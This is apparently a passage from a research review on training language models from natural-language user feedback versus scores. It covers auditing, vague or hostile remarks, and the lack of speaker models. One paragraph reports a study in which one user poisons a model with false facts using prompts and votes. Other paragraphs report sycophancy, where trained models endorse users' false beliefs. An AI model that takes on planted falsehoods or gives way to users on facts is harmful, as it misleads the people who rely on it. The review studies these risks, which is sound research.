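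Just telling a model that its answer has a problem helps it revise. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gave models flawed answers to revise. Compared with no feedback, telling a model how to fix the flaw resolved about 9–32% more cases, naming the problem resolved 6–17% more, and stating only that a problem existed resolved 3–10% more. The experiment involved no training, but the pattern resembles the theoretical result that learning where a mistake lies gives much of the benefit.

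Scores also have practical advantages. GRPO needs only a number for each answer, and the same code works whether that number comes from a maths checker, a human rater or a judge model. Tayal and colleagues think the scale that automatic judges allow increasingly justifies the loss of detail.

Numerical ratings are easy to combine across people. If some users find summaries too long and others want more detail, a developer can average their ratings for each length and choose the length with the highest average. But averaging hides the disagreement, and the chosen length may suit nobody. A feedback-conditional model can learn to satisfy either group, but someone must still decide which group's praise to condition it on.

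Scores are also easier to audit. A developer can check whether they agree with human ratings, whether they favour long answers, and when they begin to diverge from an expert's opinion, as Ye and Benton did. Models trained on feedback in words can still be partly audited. After a user asked for a more formal email, Kleine Buening and colleagues could see negative advantages on "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". A developer can check a single update this way, but it's harder to work out what thousands of updates have taught the model about users.

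Luo and colleagues object that scores aren't comparable across tasks, because praise is easier to earn on an easy problem than on a hard one. This difference matters less for GRPO than for methods that use raw scores, since GRPO only compares the scores of answers to the same prompt and rescales them by their spread.

### Vague, misdirected and hostile remarks

Critics in these experiments usually describe the problem clearly, but people often don't. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), users of conversational assistants found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong, and their comments frequently lacked the detail a model needs to improve. Luo and colleagues' model scored 2.5 points lower in maths when it learned from GPT-5-nano's casual comments instead of its professional reviews, but still 5.8 points higher than the original model. However, a language model imitating a casual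 user is probably more coherent than many real users.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on real user feedback improved performance on MTBench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder test. Having a strong model use the user's complaint to rewrite a weaker model's answer was not necessarily better than having the strong model answer from scratch. In such cases, the improvement may come mostly from the stronger model rather than from the user's feedback.

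A reply may also concern something other than the latest answer. The same study assumes that feedback refers to the most recent response but acknowledges that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one. If the user in the summary example then asks for a multiplication, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method should learn almost nothing from that request. In their illustrations, unrelated replies produced advantages close to zero, with an occasional slight reward for the previous answer. Replies that look relevant but aren't about quality are harder to handle. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) notes that a user may reject a correct answer for reasons unrelated to it. Users who leave without replying may also be dissatisfied.

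Converting reactions into scores doesn't solve these problems. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a teacher model wrote 6,506 user reactions and then labelled them to train a smaller model. It labelled about half of its own polite complaints and sarcastic remarks as approval. The study's remedy is to check each reaction for a clear verdict first and skip those without one. This avoids some false lessons, but it also discards indirect remarks, which pragmatic inference is meant to interpret.

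Hostile users can exploit both verbal feedback and scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish sincere corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show that one ordinary user can plant false facts in a model for all its users, using only prompts and up or down votes.

Flattery is also a problem for both. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong. Training with reward models can produce the same habit, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concerns models that endorse a user's false belief after training on human preferences. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the effect grows with the amount of preference data and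 is spread too thinly across it for simple filtering to remove. With feedback in words, a possible fix is to add an instruction not to give way on facts to the prompt that shows the model the user's reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles of this kind but don't test them.

Self-distillation also has a risk that doesn't depend on the user. The model is its own teacher, so it may reinforce its own misreadings. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) studies cases where this training makes a model reason worse.

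### No explicit speaker model

None of the three methods contains a speaker model. They rely on whatever the language model learned about such remarks in earlier training, so they repeat any mistakes it makes in interpreting speakers who mean exactly what they say.

Song and colleagues' feedback-prediction variant comes closest to a speaker model, because it trains a model to give each critique a probability, P(u | x, y). A full speaker model would also depend on what the critic wants. For example, a busy manager might call a summary "too long" while a lawyer calls the same summary "thin on detail". Kleine Buening and colleagues do model a user who chooses replies according to a reward, but only in their mathematical analysis.

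No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to add an explicit speaker model to this kind of training, or to compare such a model directly with a scalar score from the same remarks. In related work, *CRAFT* (2026) builds on a proof that training a language model on human preferences is mathematically equivalent to building a pragmatic speaker, with the learned reward function as the listener. The speaker there is the language model, not the person giving feedback. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) does model the person, using a Rational Speech Acts listener to work out what users mean when they query a database in ordinary language, but it uses the result to clarify the current query rather than to train a model.

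The omission matters most when a model learns from many people. If the training data doesn't record who wrote each remark, a feedback-conditional policy learns one average meaning of "nice" for people who say it about everything and people who rarely say it.
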